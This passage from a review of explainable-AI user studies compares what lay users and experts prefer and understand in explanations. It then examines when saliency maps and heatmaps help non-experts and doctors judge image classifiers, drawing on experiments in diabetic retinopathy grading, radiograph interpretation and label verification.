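This is stronger evidence than the two smaller studies provide, because it compares how well people did with simple and complex displays. But it is a limited test of professional expertise, since the researchers recruited participants through an online platform and the more experienced ones were not necessarily specialists. The questions tested whether people could read a chart of one prediction, whereas Naqvi and colleagues' experts wanted dense plots to look for patterns across many passengers and form hypotheses.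 A display can be valuable for that work even if it is useless for reading a single prediction.

### What lay users prefer and what they understand

Studies of people without technical training have mostly compared formats, such as charts and text. In 2021, Szymanski and two co-authors tested visual and textual explanations with users of different expertise. According to *Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that users preferred the visual explanations, but lay users performed better with the textual ones.

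Two years later, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues described the 2021 result in *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* as a case of lay users misinterpreting certain complex explanations but still preferring them to simpler ones. This is the opposite of the expected preference for simple explanations among non-experts, and following it would have left people with a worse understanding. The paper also cites the 2021 study as evidence that lay users can understand more when an explanation combines text and visuals.

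Their own study tested such a combination with 262 people who had experienced chronic pain. Participants described a recent flare-up in an app, which then recommended a lesson or exercise. For example, someone who reported being frightened might get a lesson on mindfulness. In the textual explanation, they would read that negative emotions make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can reduce those emotions. The visual explanation showed which themes in the person's entry had most influenced the recommendation, much as an input attribution does.

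Each participant first used either visuals or text, then both together. Of those who started with visuals, 83.7% preferred the combination, as did 73.7% of those who started with text. People liked the visuals for giving a quick overview, but some mistook them for a summary of what they had typed in rather than an explanation. Participants found the text more informative but harder to scan.

Participants rated the combination as more useful than either format alone, but their ratings of trust, transparency and satisfaction were not significantly higher. They always saw the combination second, when they already knew the app, which may have raised its ratings. The study also did not measure understanding, which is a serious gap because the 2021 result had already shown that lay users could prefer a format they misread.

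Ain and colleagues found a much stronger preference for visuals in a system that recommends videos and articles to students by matching them to concepts the student has marked as not understood. One version of the explanation used coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud to show how closely an item matched each concept. The other gave the same similarity scores in words. Of 54 participants, 46 preferred the visual version, often because it was quick or easy to understand. They also trusted the system a little more with it (5.64 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale) and were slightly more satisfied.

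The visual version may have had an unfair advantage, because its coloured bands were visible at once, while users of the textual version had to press a button to see the matching scores. Still, the participants' answers fit the idea that non-experts prefer simple explanations. Two-thirds of them (36) said that the most detailed level of explanation, which covered every key phrase in an item, was unnecessary for deciding whether to watch a video.

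Ain and colleagues conclude from such comments that an explanation in this kind of system need not be complete or truthful about the system, and that comprehensibility matters more. Their evidence doesn't support the claim about truthfulness, because participants said they wanted less information, but nobody asked them whether they would accept wrong information. The study also had no task that could show whether a shorter explanation had misled someone.

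### Familiarity with the data

People find an explanation harder to use when they don't know the material, whatever kind of explanation they prefer. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, demonstrated this by showing images of handwritten digits to 96 native English speakers in the US, the UK and Ireland. Half of the images showed Arabic numerals, such as 3 and 5, which everyone could read. The other half showed numerals from Kannada, an Indian language, which the researchers expected to be unfamiliar.

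Participants saw a digit, the classifier's answer, and an explanation consisting of three similar images from the training data. They rated how much they agreed that the answer was correct and how helpful the explanation was. Before each half of the study, they saw a typical, labelled example of every digit so they had something to compare with. The classifier was wrong on 9 of the 21 images in each half.

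Participants recognised almost all of the classifier's correct answers for familiar digits and 90% for unfamiliar ones. They identified 77% of its mistakes with familiar digits but only 43% with unfamiliar ones, though they spent about 15 seconds on a mistake in either case.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the explanations of mistakes 3.71 for unfamiliar digits and 3.49 for familiar ones. Their trust in the system and their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two halves of the study. A developer relying on these ratings would not have noticed that participants missed most of the errors in one half.

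Ford and Keane conclude that the example images failed to help people spot mistakes with unfamiliar digits. Strictly, the study can't show this, because everyone saw the examples. The same people judged both familiar and unfamiliar digits, so the experiment varied familiarity and did not compare experts with non-experts. One advantage of this design is that differences in intelligence or motivation between two groups can't explain the result.

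People probably had difficulty because they didn't know how much a Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Anyone who grew up with the numeral 2 knows that it can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. Ford and Keane suggest giving non-experts information about this variation. If they are right, non-experts sometimes need a fuller explanation than experts do, because experts already have the missing knowledge.

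An experiment by Dikmen and Burns, which Ford and Keane describe, supports this idea. Non-experts made investment decisions with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who were also told why each factor affects an investment made fewer risky choices, sometimes against the assistant's advice. They also trusted the assistant less, which was reasonable given its mistakes.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension is a double-edged sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations. They over-generalised from them, read things into them that weren't there, and were overconfident when they did so. For example, a bar chart of SHAP scores that ranks age first might lead someone to assume that changing a person's age would change the prediction, which SHAP scores don't guarantee.

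Ford and Keane's study is the only one of these that used images, and it explained them with other images, not with saliency maps. Famiglini and colleagues studied radiologists working with images, and Borowski and colleagues tested both lay and expert participants on images, but most studies of preferred detail use tables or text, so their results may not apply to saliency maps. A more detailed explanation of a loan decision lists more facts about the applicant, whereas a more detailed saliency map could have sharper edges, more marked regions or a number for each region, and people might like one of these changes and dislike another.

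### How much detail people want

Consumers don't always choose the shorter explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed online workers pairs of explanations for an automated decision and asked which they would prefer if they were the consumer. The explanations listed either three or six factors, such as websites the consumer had visited.

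In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of online advertisements and of refused loans. In both cases, they preferred explanations with six factors to those with three. According to the fitted model, an average respondent would choose six factors about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% of the time for loans, other things being equal. In the second study, 960 people judged loan decisions that varied in loan size and outcome. They again preferred six factors, but the difference was not significant when the bank had refused a small loan.

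The kind of detail people wanted also depended on the decision. For advertisements, they preferred general categories, such as "sports websites", to the names of particular sites, but for loans they preferred specific facts. They generally disliked counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, except after a refusal. This makes sense, because someone refused a loan has reason to want to know what would have led to approval.

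The participants chose for a fictional consumer, so the results may partly reflect what they thought other people would like. The study also compared only lists of three and six factors. It shows that three was often too few, but not how many would be too many or whether six helped anyone understand the decision better.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found an upper limit by testing explanations that contained everything a system had used. The system reasons by logical rules and detects events such as fog or illegal fishing. The researchers shortened its written explanations in three ways: by removing restatements and basic logical steps, by removing the general rules that connect facts to a conclusion, or by removing background knowledge about the subject. Participants saw a shorter and a longer version side by side and rated both on statements from Hoffman and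 colleagues' satisfaction scale.

The 111 lay participants in the analysis generally rated the longer version higher. They particularly valued the general rules, because without these an explanation could read as a list of unconnected facts. But when the researchers compared the fullest version with one that left out only the restatements and basic logical steps, 65% said the fullest version contained no extra helpful information. Participants also had little use for obvious statements, such as one in an explanation of a heatwave warning that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25 degrees.

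Five participants with a defence background followed much the same pattern. They usually rated the longer version slightly higher, but objected to repetition and trivial steps. One welcomed a definition that a simpler explanation would have left out, because the system's legal category of "illegal fishing activities" could apply even if no one had caught a fish. They wanted detail when it told them something they did not already know. Five people are too few for a reliable comparison with the lay group, and the study measured ratings, not whether anyone made better decisions.

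Experts may sometimes want less explanation than non-experts. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies and treated knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI separately. They report that people who know the subject rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. These experts want brief answers they can act on from a conversational system, while newcomers to the subject prefer it to explain the concepts as well. Experts in data analysis want control over the methods.

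These differences could explain some of the disagreement between studies. A data scientist exploring a dataset and a doctor choosing a treatment are both experts, but a dense plot that helps the data scientist may only delay the doctor. Ziadeh and Knoche blame many of the field's contradictory findings on researchers who describe their tasks too vaguely or don't test with the people who would use the system.

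### Need for cognition

Personality might be a better predictor than expertise of how much detail people want. Psychologists call a person's enjoyment of mentally demanding activities "need for cognition". There is only weak evidence that people with a high need for cognition want fuller explanations, and some evidence points the other way.

In Szymanski and colleagues' study of pain advice, people with a high need for cognition trusted the combination of text and visuals 4 points less than the single format on a 100-point scale, while people with a low need for cognition trusted it 2 points more. The pattern was similar for transparency and usefulness. Both groups still preferred the combination by about the same margin, so a person could prefer the fuller explanation while rating it less trustworthy. The differences in all three ratings are small, and none would pass the stricter threshold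 the study used for its main comparisons.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that these participants had little need for more information because most people agreed with the app's recommendations. They cite an earlier study of music recommendations in which people with a low need for cognition generally benefited from additional explanations, while people with a high need for cognition benefited only when a recommendation was unexpected.

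Other studies found no effect. In Ain and colleagues' experiment, need for cognition, technical expertise and familiarity with charts did not change how people responded to visual and textual explanations, but with 54 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Ramon and colleagues used a related measure, a short test of whether people stop to question their first answer. In the first study, people who scored higher were no more likely to want six factors than three. For loan decisions, they did prefer specific facts to general categories more strongly.

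Since neither expertise nor personality reliably predicts how much detail someone wants, one option is to let people choose. Naqvi, Ain, Szymanski and their respective colleagues all recommend some form of layered explanation, which starts with the essentials and lets users open the rest. None of them compared such a design with one that shows everything at once. Layering also depends on users noticing that they need more, and someone who has confidently misread a simple chart has no reason to look further. The novices in Naqvi and colleagues' study got better at reading dense plots during a session where they were shown the plots and asked to think aloud. If they had needed to click a button to see the plots, some might never have done so.

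## When do saliency maps help non-experts decide?

Saliency maps help non-experts mainly when the answer depends on where in an image to look. A map can show that a model relies on the background instead of the animal it is supposed to classify, or show a learner which part of a leaf distinguishes two plants. When people have to decide what an ordinary photograph shows, a map rarely makes them more accurate and can lead them to accept a wrong answer.

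The broadest evidence comes from a review of 68 user studies, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024). Müller searched for studies in February 2024 and included only those that measured how well people performed a task with saliency maps, so ratings of trust or satisfaction didn't count. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople. Another 16.2% didn't describe their participants, who were probably laypeople too. Domain experts took part in 8.8%, AI experts in 5.9%, and people with a technical background, such as computer science students, in 7.4%.

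### What the review's counts mean

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with a baseline without explanations. Among these, 55.3% found at least one benefit, 70.2% at least one null effect and 29.8% at least one harmful effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can have several outcomes. For example, a study is counted under both benefit and harm if maps helped people when the model was wrong but misled them when it was right.

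The counts show how often an outcome appeared, but not how large it was. A study in which maps raised accuracy by 20 points in every condition counts the same as one in which they raised it by 2 points in a single condition. Studies with more conditions also have more chances to find each outcome. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. Some of the benefits also appear to be improvements over random guessing, which is much easier to beat than the performance of people working without a map.

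Müller therefore warns against overinterpreting the percentages and looks at which kinds of study found benefits. The task mattered most. Maps helped more often in AI-focused tasks (questions about the model), mainly when the model was wrong. They rarely helped in image-focused tasks (questions about the image), and only when the model was right.

One explanation for the AI-focused results is that people assume the images they find easy are also easy for a model. In a 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, which Müller describes, maps helped people realise that a classifier could fail on a picture they found easy, but made them worse at predicting its correct answers.

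The claim about image-focused tasks has less support. Müller bases it on a study of doctors, two studies that used maps to teach categories, and two that had people predict a classifier's answers, but the review's own table lists the last two as AI-focused. Müller admits that the two kinds of task are hard to tell apart. For example, deciding whether part of an image matches a word counts as image-focused, but deciding whether to accept a model's label can count as AI-focused.

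### Predicting a classifier's answers

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which saliency maps had a small benefit. The 64 participants had a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning. They predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each prediction, they saw the classifier's results on 12 similar photographs: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so participants had to learn something about the classifier that applied to new images.

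Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it was less than one photograph out of 14. Both groups did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time, who would have been right 71% of the time because the classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs. Participants did worst on the classifier's mistakes, where they were right less than half the time. Showing the classifier's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

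The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier responded to. With maps, 83.9% of these were features a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% without. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, which can affect a classifier but have no single location to highlight.

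*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with online workers, in which saliency maps sometimes helped a lot and sometimes did not help at all. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They saw maps only with the five training images, because a map shown during the test could have given away the answer.

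Each experiment had about 240 participants in eight groups. One group trained without maps. Another saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but did not depend on the classifier. The other six each saw maps from a different attribution method.

The experiments differed in what people had to work out:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The classifier had learned from a biased set of pictures and told the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers were wrong, so being able to recognise a husky was no help.
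- *Leaves.* The classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. They had to find subtler signs, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- *Foxes.* The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong. People had to work out when it would make this mistake.

The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests for five of the groups. A plain gradient map shows how strongly each pixel affects the class score, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. An asterisk marks results significantly better than those from training without a map.

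| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |

When the classifier relied on the background, Grad-CAM improved people's predictions by about 21 percentage points, and this advantage hardly changed with practice. When people judged leaves, the advantage of maps was smaller and mostly came early. After the first five images, the group with plain gradient maps was right 83.2% of the time and the group without maps 70.1%. After 15 images, the two groups were right 82.4% and 78.6% of the time. Some people seem to have found the signs without a map once they had seen enough leaves.

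The unrelated maps were of little or no help in any of the experiments, so the real maps are unlikely to have helped just by giving people something extra to look at.

None of the six methods helped with foxes. Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, had the lowest average for the foxes. A developer who tested it only on the husky task would have greatly overestimated how useful it is for understanding a classifier's mistakes.

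### Why the maps failed with foxes

Colin and colleagues found that low faithfulness to the classifier did not explain the fox maps' failure. They measured faithfulness with deletion, one of the metrics that Kares and colleagues used. Across the experiments, methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Some of the least useful methods in the husky and leaf experiments had among the best scores.

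The fox maps were also no more complicated than the others, judging by how well the image files compressed. They differed from the others because the regions they marked on the two kinds of fox looked very similar, as measured by a program that estimates how alike two pieces of an image look to people. The more similar the marked regions of the two classes were, the less the maps helped.

Müller uses this result to explain the wider pattern, on the grounds that a map shows where the important part of an image is but not what the model detected there. Location is enough when a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, because the viewer can see that the model is relying on the background. But when a map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. A map also adds little when someone only has to name the animal in a photograph, because most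 people can find it without help.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The correlation comes from only three tasks, which differed in many ways besides how similar the marked regions were. A better test would vary only this similarity.

In a later study, Fel and colleagues (2023) used the same three kinds of task and combined maps with example images showing what the classifier had detected in the marked regions. According to Müller's table, the combination worked best for detecting bias and for distinguishing leaves, but it didn't help with foxes either. So the lack of information about what the classifier detected may be only part of the problem. The examples may have been too hard to interpret, or the classifier's confusion may not have followed a rule that people could learn from a few pictures.

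### Deciding whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested saliency maps with 320 lay participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of mostly everyday objects and animals, and the others judged photographs of dogs. Participants first saw a short definition of the label a classifier had given the photograph, along with three typical examples. They then saw the photograph with the label and the classifier's confidence score, and decided whether the label was right.

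One group had no further help. Two groups saw a map of the classifier's decision, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that strongly supports the label. A fourth group saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier. The fifth saw the three training images from the labelled class that were most similar to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation.

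The classifier labeled only a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest had been altered to fool it. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Help in addition to the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
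| Score and heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Score and three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Saliency maps made little difference on ImageNet. On dog images, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar images did significantly worse than those who saw only the score.

Saliency maps look more helpful when the proportion of classifier mistakes is realistic. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered photographs to match how often the classifier is right in normal use. By this measure, people with only the score decided correctly on 84.79% of ImageNet photographs, and people with a heatmap on up to 88.77%. Müller lists this experiment as a null effect, so the review's count leaves out a possible gain of about four points.

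That gain may have little to do with explaining the classifier, though, because the group whose heatmap ignored the classifier also did better than the group with only the score. Any heatmap might help by making people look at the object more carefully.

With dogs, however, a simple rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence score was right 81.14% of the time under the same weighting. People did worse than this rule whether they saw the score alone or any of the heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because most people can check whether a photograph shows a cauldron but don't know enough about dogs to check a breed. Ford and Keane found a similar problem with unfamiliar digits, where people missed most of the classifier's mistakes. In the dog task, the group that saw similar images was right 82.88% of the time, slightly more often than the rule, although these images had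 hurt performance when most of the labels were wrong.

Knowing about machine learning may not make heatmaps more useful for this task. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the field on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%, and the six who used similar images averaged 76.67%. These groups are very small, and no experts worked without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped or hurt them.

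Standard heatmap metrics also poorly predicted how accurately people made decisions. Three localisation metrics, which compare the heatmap with a box around the object, had correlations with people's accuracy that were often close to zero and never above 0.22. People could often decide correctly even when the heatmap mostly missed the object.

Other image-focused studies in Müller's review had similar results. In one by Chu and colleagues, people estimated the age of faces, and neither normal nor distorted maps affected their accuracy. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but couldn't translate wrinkles into an exact age.

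In some experiments from HIVE, a 2022 project by Kim and colleagues, people saw an image with four possible classes, each with its own map but only a generic name such as "class 1". With the maps as their only clue, participants did better than random guessing. But Müller considers this a weak test, because it doesn't show that people would do better with maps than with the ordinary class names. The maps also didn't help participants distinguish the classifier's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

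### Why people accept wrong labels

In other HIVE experiments, maps made people more inclined to believe a prediction was right even when it was wrong. Müller found this overreliance in several studies. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels for the altered photographs of dogs, and the confidence score alone helped most with these images. In a 2023 study of handwritten digits by Cau and colleagues, people with maps agreed more with the model when its confidence was low and less when it was high, which is the opposite of what they should have done.

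A likely reason is that a map can look sensible even when the label is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often highlight the main object. If a classifier gets a dog's breed wrong, the map still covers the dog, and a viewer may infer that the classifier used the right part of the image and gave the right label. Müller suspects the same problem in HIVE.

Better maps may even make this worse. In an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. In several other studies, seriously distorted maps reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Müller thinks map quality matters little when the task doesn't require people to know where something is.

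*Disentangling Hallucinations* offers a mathematical explanation for misleading maps in models that match images with text. These models represent each word or phrase as a vector, which is a list of numbers that gives a direction in a space with many dimensions. Related words have similar directions. If the vectors for "dog" and "sheep" have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, the vector for "sheep" splits into two parts:

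$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; \mathbf{a}_{\text{dog}} + \mathbf{r}$$

The first part is what "sheep" shares with "dog", and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remainder. Many methods produce a map that depends roughly linearly on the word's vector, so the map splits in the same way:

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\mathbf{r}}$$

A map for "sheep" therefore contains a weaker copy of the map for "dog", so it can highlight a dog in a photograph with no sheep. The overlap is often large. Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, $\cos\theta$ averaged 0.59.

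The correction removes the parts that a word shares with related words before producing the map. In the user study, participants named the class a map pointed to more accurately and with more confidence when they saw a corrected map than when they saw a standard one. Corrected maps might also make a wrong label less convincing, but the study can't show whether they reduce overreliance, because every participant had a map and none had to decide whether a model was right.

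### Learning to recognise categories

Müller found that maps consistently helped with one kind of image-focused task: learning to distinguish similar categories. In 2018, Mac Aodha and colleagues used maps as feedback while teaching people to recognise butterflies, eye diseases and Chinese characters. Wang and Vasconcelos did the same with birds in 2023. In both studies, the maps made learners more accurate in a later test.

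This fits the idea that maps are useful for showing where to look. A beginner may be able to see the marking that distinguishes two butterflies but not know that it matters. Once a map has highlighted it, they can look for it themselves. The leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues worked in much the same way, although its participants were learning to predict a classifier's answers.

Nguyen and colleagues' dog experiment also used very similar categories, but people had only five practice questions with feedback to learn them before judging labels that were mostly wrong. A map of a wrong prediction may also draw attention to features that don't distinguish the breeds. Together, these studies suggest that maps are better for teaching people to classify images than for helping untrained people check a classifier's answers.

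Only two publications in the review tested this kind of teaching directly. Both combined maps with a strategy for choosing which examples to show, so simply adding Grad-CAM to a set of flashcards might not give the same benefit.

Maps might also help people find small or hidden objects. Müller cites older research on visual inspection in which correct highlights consistently improved performance, while incorrect ones made people miss targets or report things that weren't there. Some studies had tested saliency maps for this purpose, but Müller excluded them because they didn't separate the benefit of the map from that of the AI's advice.

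### Quick decisions

There is little evidence that saliency maps suit non-experts who have to decide quickly, even though the maps look easy to take in at a glance. Only 10 of the 68 studies in Müller's review (14.7%) measured how long people took. Müller cites three studies, on recognising digits, choosing chess moves and finding mines in sonar images, in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them. Only one study in the review's table found that people were faster with maps than without them, and it tested doctors.

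A map often adds work because the viewer has to compare it with the original image and decide what the highlighted area means. It could save time if it replaced a long search, but most of the studies used images where the main object was easy to find.

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, tested how much people could understand from a brief look. They showed 176 online participants pictures of facial expressions for 33 to 167 milliseconds. The pictures were photographs, saliency maps, simple outlines, or sketches from the researchers' own method, which draws the lines that matter most for the prediction. Participants then chose one of six expressions, such as happy or disgusted, and selected the facial movements they had noticed.

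People were worst at naming the expression when they saw saliency maps. Having longer to look helped them with every other kind of picture, but not with the maps. When they had only 33 milliseconds to look, they did better with outlines and the new sketches than with the full photograph, so a simplified picture can help people who have very little time.

This was a harsh test for saliency maps because participants saw them without the photograph, and people can't tell from a patch of colour over the mouth whether someone is smiling or grimacing. When the researchers instead used the map to hide the less important parts of the photograph, people found the expression easier to recognise. The experiment tested only whether people could interpret the picture, so it can't show whether a map over a normal photograph would help them decide faster whether a model is right.

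Maps could also confuse people who had plenty of time. Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten people without clinical training as they looked for signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. One participant said the saliency map was too blurred to show the lesion's true border, and an irregular border is a warning sign. The same person also saw a version that greyed out less important areas, and mistook the effect of the mask for uneven colour in the lesion, another warning sign.

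## Do heatmaps help doctors and other domain experts?

In several studies, doctors became more accurate when they saw an AI's diagnosis, but adding a heatmap rarely made much further difference. Müller likewise concluded that maps usually did not help domain experts classify images from their own field. But heatmaps have helped eye doctors grade some diseased eyes, and marks on X-rays have helped doctors who are not radiologists. Maps have also led experts to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

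### Grading diabetic eye disease

Doctors screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, with photographs of the back of the eye. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 of these photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. They worked without help, with a model's grade, or with the grade and a heatmap.

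The heatmaps came from a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and changes it in small steps until it becomes the photograph $x$. At each step, the method computes how much the model's score $F$ would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. The attribution of pixel $i$ is the average of these gradients along the way, multiplied by the pixel's total change:

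$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The pixels' attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Because every pixel has its own value, the map can mark lesions that would be lost in Grad-CAM's blurry regions.

Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, describe the experiment slightly differently, with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. They report that doctors working alone chose the correct severity grade, out of five, for 47.5% of diseased eyes. Doctors who saw the model's grade were right 56.9% of the time, about as often as the model itself (57.5%). When they also saw the heatmap, they were right 61.5% of the time. Each of the doctors' averages has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way,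 so the gain from the heatmap is less certain than the gain from the grade.

In most cases the heatmap added nothing to the grade. It helped when the eye was diseased and the model was uncertain, when the photograph was of poor quality, or when it showed signs of advanced disease that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

For patients without the eye disease, however, doctors were less accurate when they had the model's help, according to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Müller attributes this harm to the maps, which led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

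A likely reason is that a heatmap has no clear way to show that nothing is wrong. A healthy retina has no lesion to mark, but the model's score still depends on some of the pixels, and the map colours them. With integrated gradients, some pixels can raise the disease score even if others lower it by more, so a photograph with a low score can still have marked spots. A doctor may mistake these spots for lesions. This matters in screening, where most patients are healthy and even a small rise in false diagnoses affects many people.

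One way to limit the problem is to show a map only when the model predicts disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a screening system, NaIA-RD, that does this. It groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and draws a circle around each one. Doctors no longer see marks on eyes that the model classifies as healthy, but when the model wrongly predicts disease, the circles may still make the error more convincing.

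Grading also took 10 to 30 seconds longer per image with the model's help, according to Nale's (2018) report on a conference talk by Sayres, who considered this reasonable for a better decision. For someone who grades 200 images a day, that would add 33 to 100 minutes of work. The extra time shrank as the doctors got used to the system, so a short trial could overestimate it.

### Is it the map or the diagnosis that helps?

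Some experiments make it hard to tell whether the map or the AI's diagnosis helped. Müller describes a 2023 study by Jungmann and colleagues in which maps alone did not make medical diagnoses more accurate, but maps together with the AI's predictions and confidence scores did. A map alone shows which region influenced the AI's output, but not whether the AI classified that region as diseased. The improvement with all three may have come mostly from the predictions.

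*Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested maps on a harder medical task, grading brain tumours called gliomas. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded 25 MRI scans, judging every scan first without help and then with the AI's prediction and explanation. According to Müller, the maps did not improve the surgeons' accuracy, and surgeons who had them did no better than the AI alone.

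The AI in this study was 88.0% accurate, which left little room for an explanation to help. A surgeon who copied every prediction could expect to get about 22 of the 25 scans right. To improve on that, a heatmap would have to help the surgeon spot some of the roughly three wrong predictions without making them doubt the correct ones.

Two studies of the spine found that doctors did better with maps. In a pilot study by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, seven doctors were significantly more accurate at finding fractures on X-rays with the AI's support, although they did not judge the maps significantly useful. Beresnev and Gusarova found that radiologists diagnosed spinal problems more accurately with Grad-CAM maps alongside the usual MRI images. If a study compares doctors who have maps with doctors who have no AI at all, the improvement may come from the AI's opinion rather than the maps.

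Heatmaps have had mixed results outside medicine too. In a 2023 study by Richard and colleagues, heatmaps did not help experts classify sonar images of mines more accurately. In a 2019 study by Puri and colleagues, one kind of map greatly helped experienced chess players choose their moves, but two others made them play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions. The players also tended to miss important features that a map had left out.

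### A heatmap before the diagnosis

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. For each image, participants first decided on their own whether there was an abnormality, then decided again with a Grad-CAM heatmap, before they knew what the AI had concluded. After going through all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence and made a final decision.

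The researchers deliberately used an AI that had done well in the laboratory but did poorly on images from a hospital. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions at each stage.

| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all examinations | 49.9 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| Qualified, all examinations | 57.4 | 57.5 | 64.9 |
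| Students, abnormality present | 63.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
| Qualified, abnormality present | 68.4 | 64.5 | 84.8 |
| Students, no abnormality | 39.9 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Qualified, no abnormality | 49.2 | 52.2 | 49.9 |

When there was an abnormality, the heatmap made decisions worse. With the two groups weighted equally, accuracy fell from 65.85% to 57.62% after the heatmap and rose to 72.35% after the diagnosis. Both changes were statistically significant. With diabetic eyes, by contrast, maps helped when disease was present.

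The difference may come from the quality and timing of the maps. The ophthalmologists saw detailed maps together with the model's grade, while the radiographers saw coarse maps from a poor model before they saw the model's answer. A radiographer who had spotted a fracture might have doubted it when the map highlighted another part of the bone.

All participants went through the stages in the same order, and no group took a second look without a heatmap, so some changes could have come from looking again. Only three participants used a diagnostic workstation, while 40 used a phone. This probably contributed to the participants' low accuracy before they had any help, and it makes the results a poor guide to work in a hospital.

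Participants' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a six-point scale during the study, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong, but they still followed some of its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell between participants' first and last decisions, by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 points for qualified radiographers.

### Comparing maps with experts' own markings

Experts often look for an abnormality in a different place from where a heatmap marks it. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) studied 12 radiographers with the extra training needed to write diagnostic reports. Each looked at 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, marked any abnormality, and then compared their marks with a Grad-CAM heatmap.

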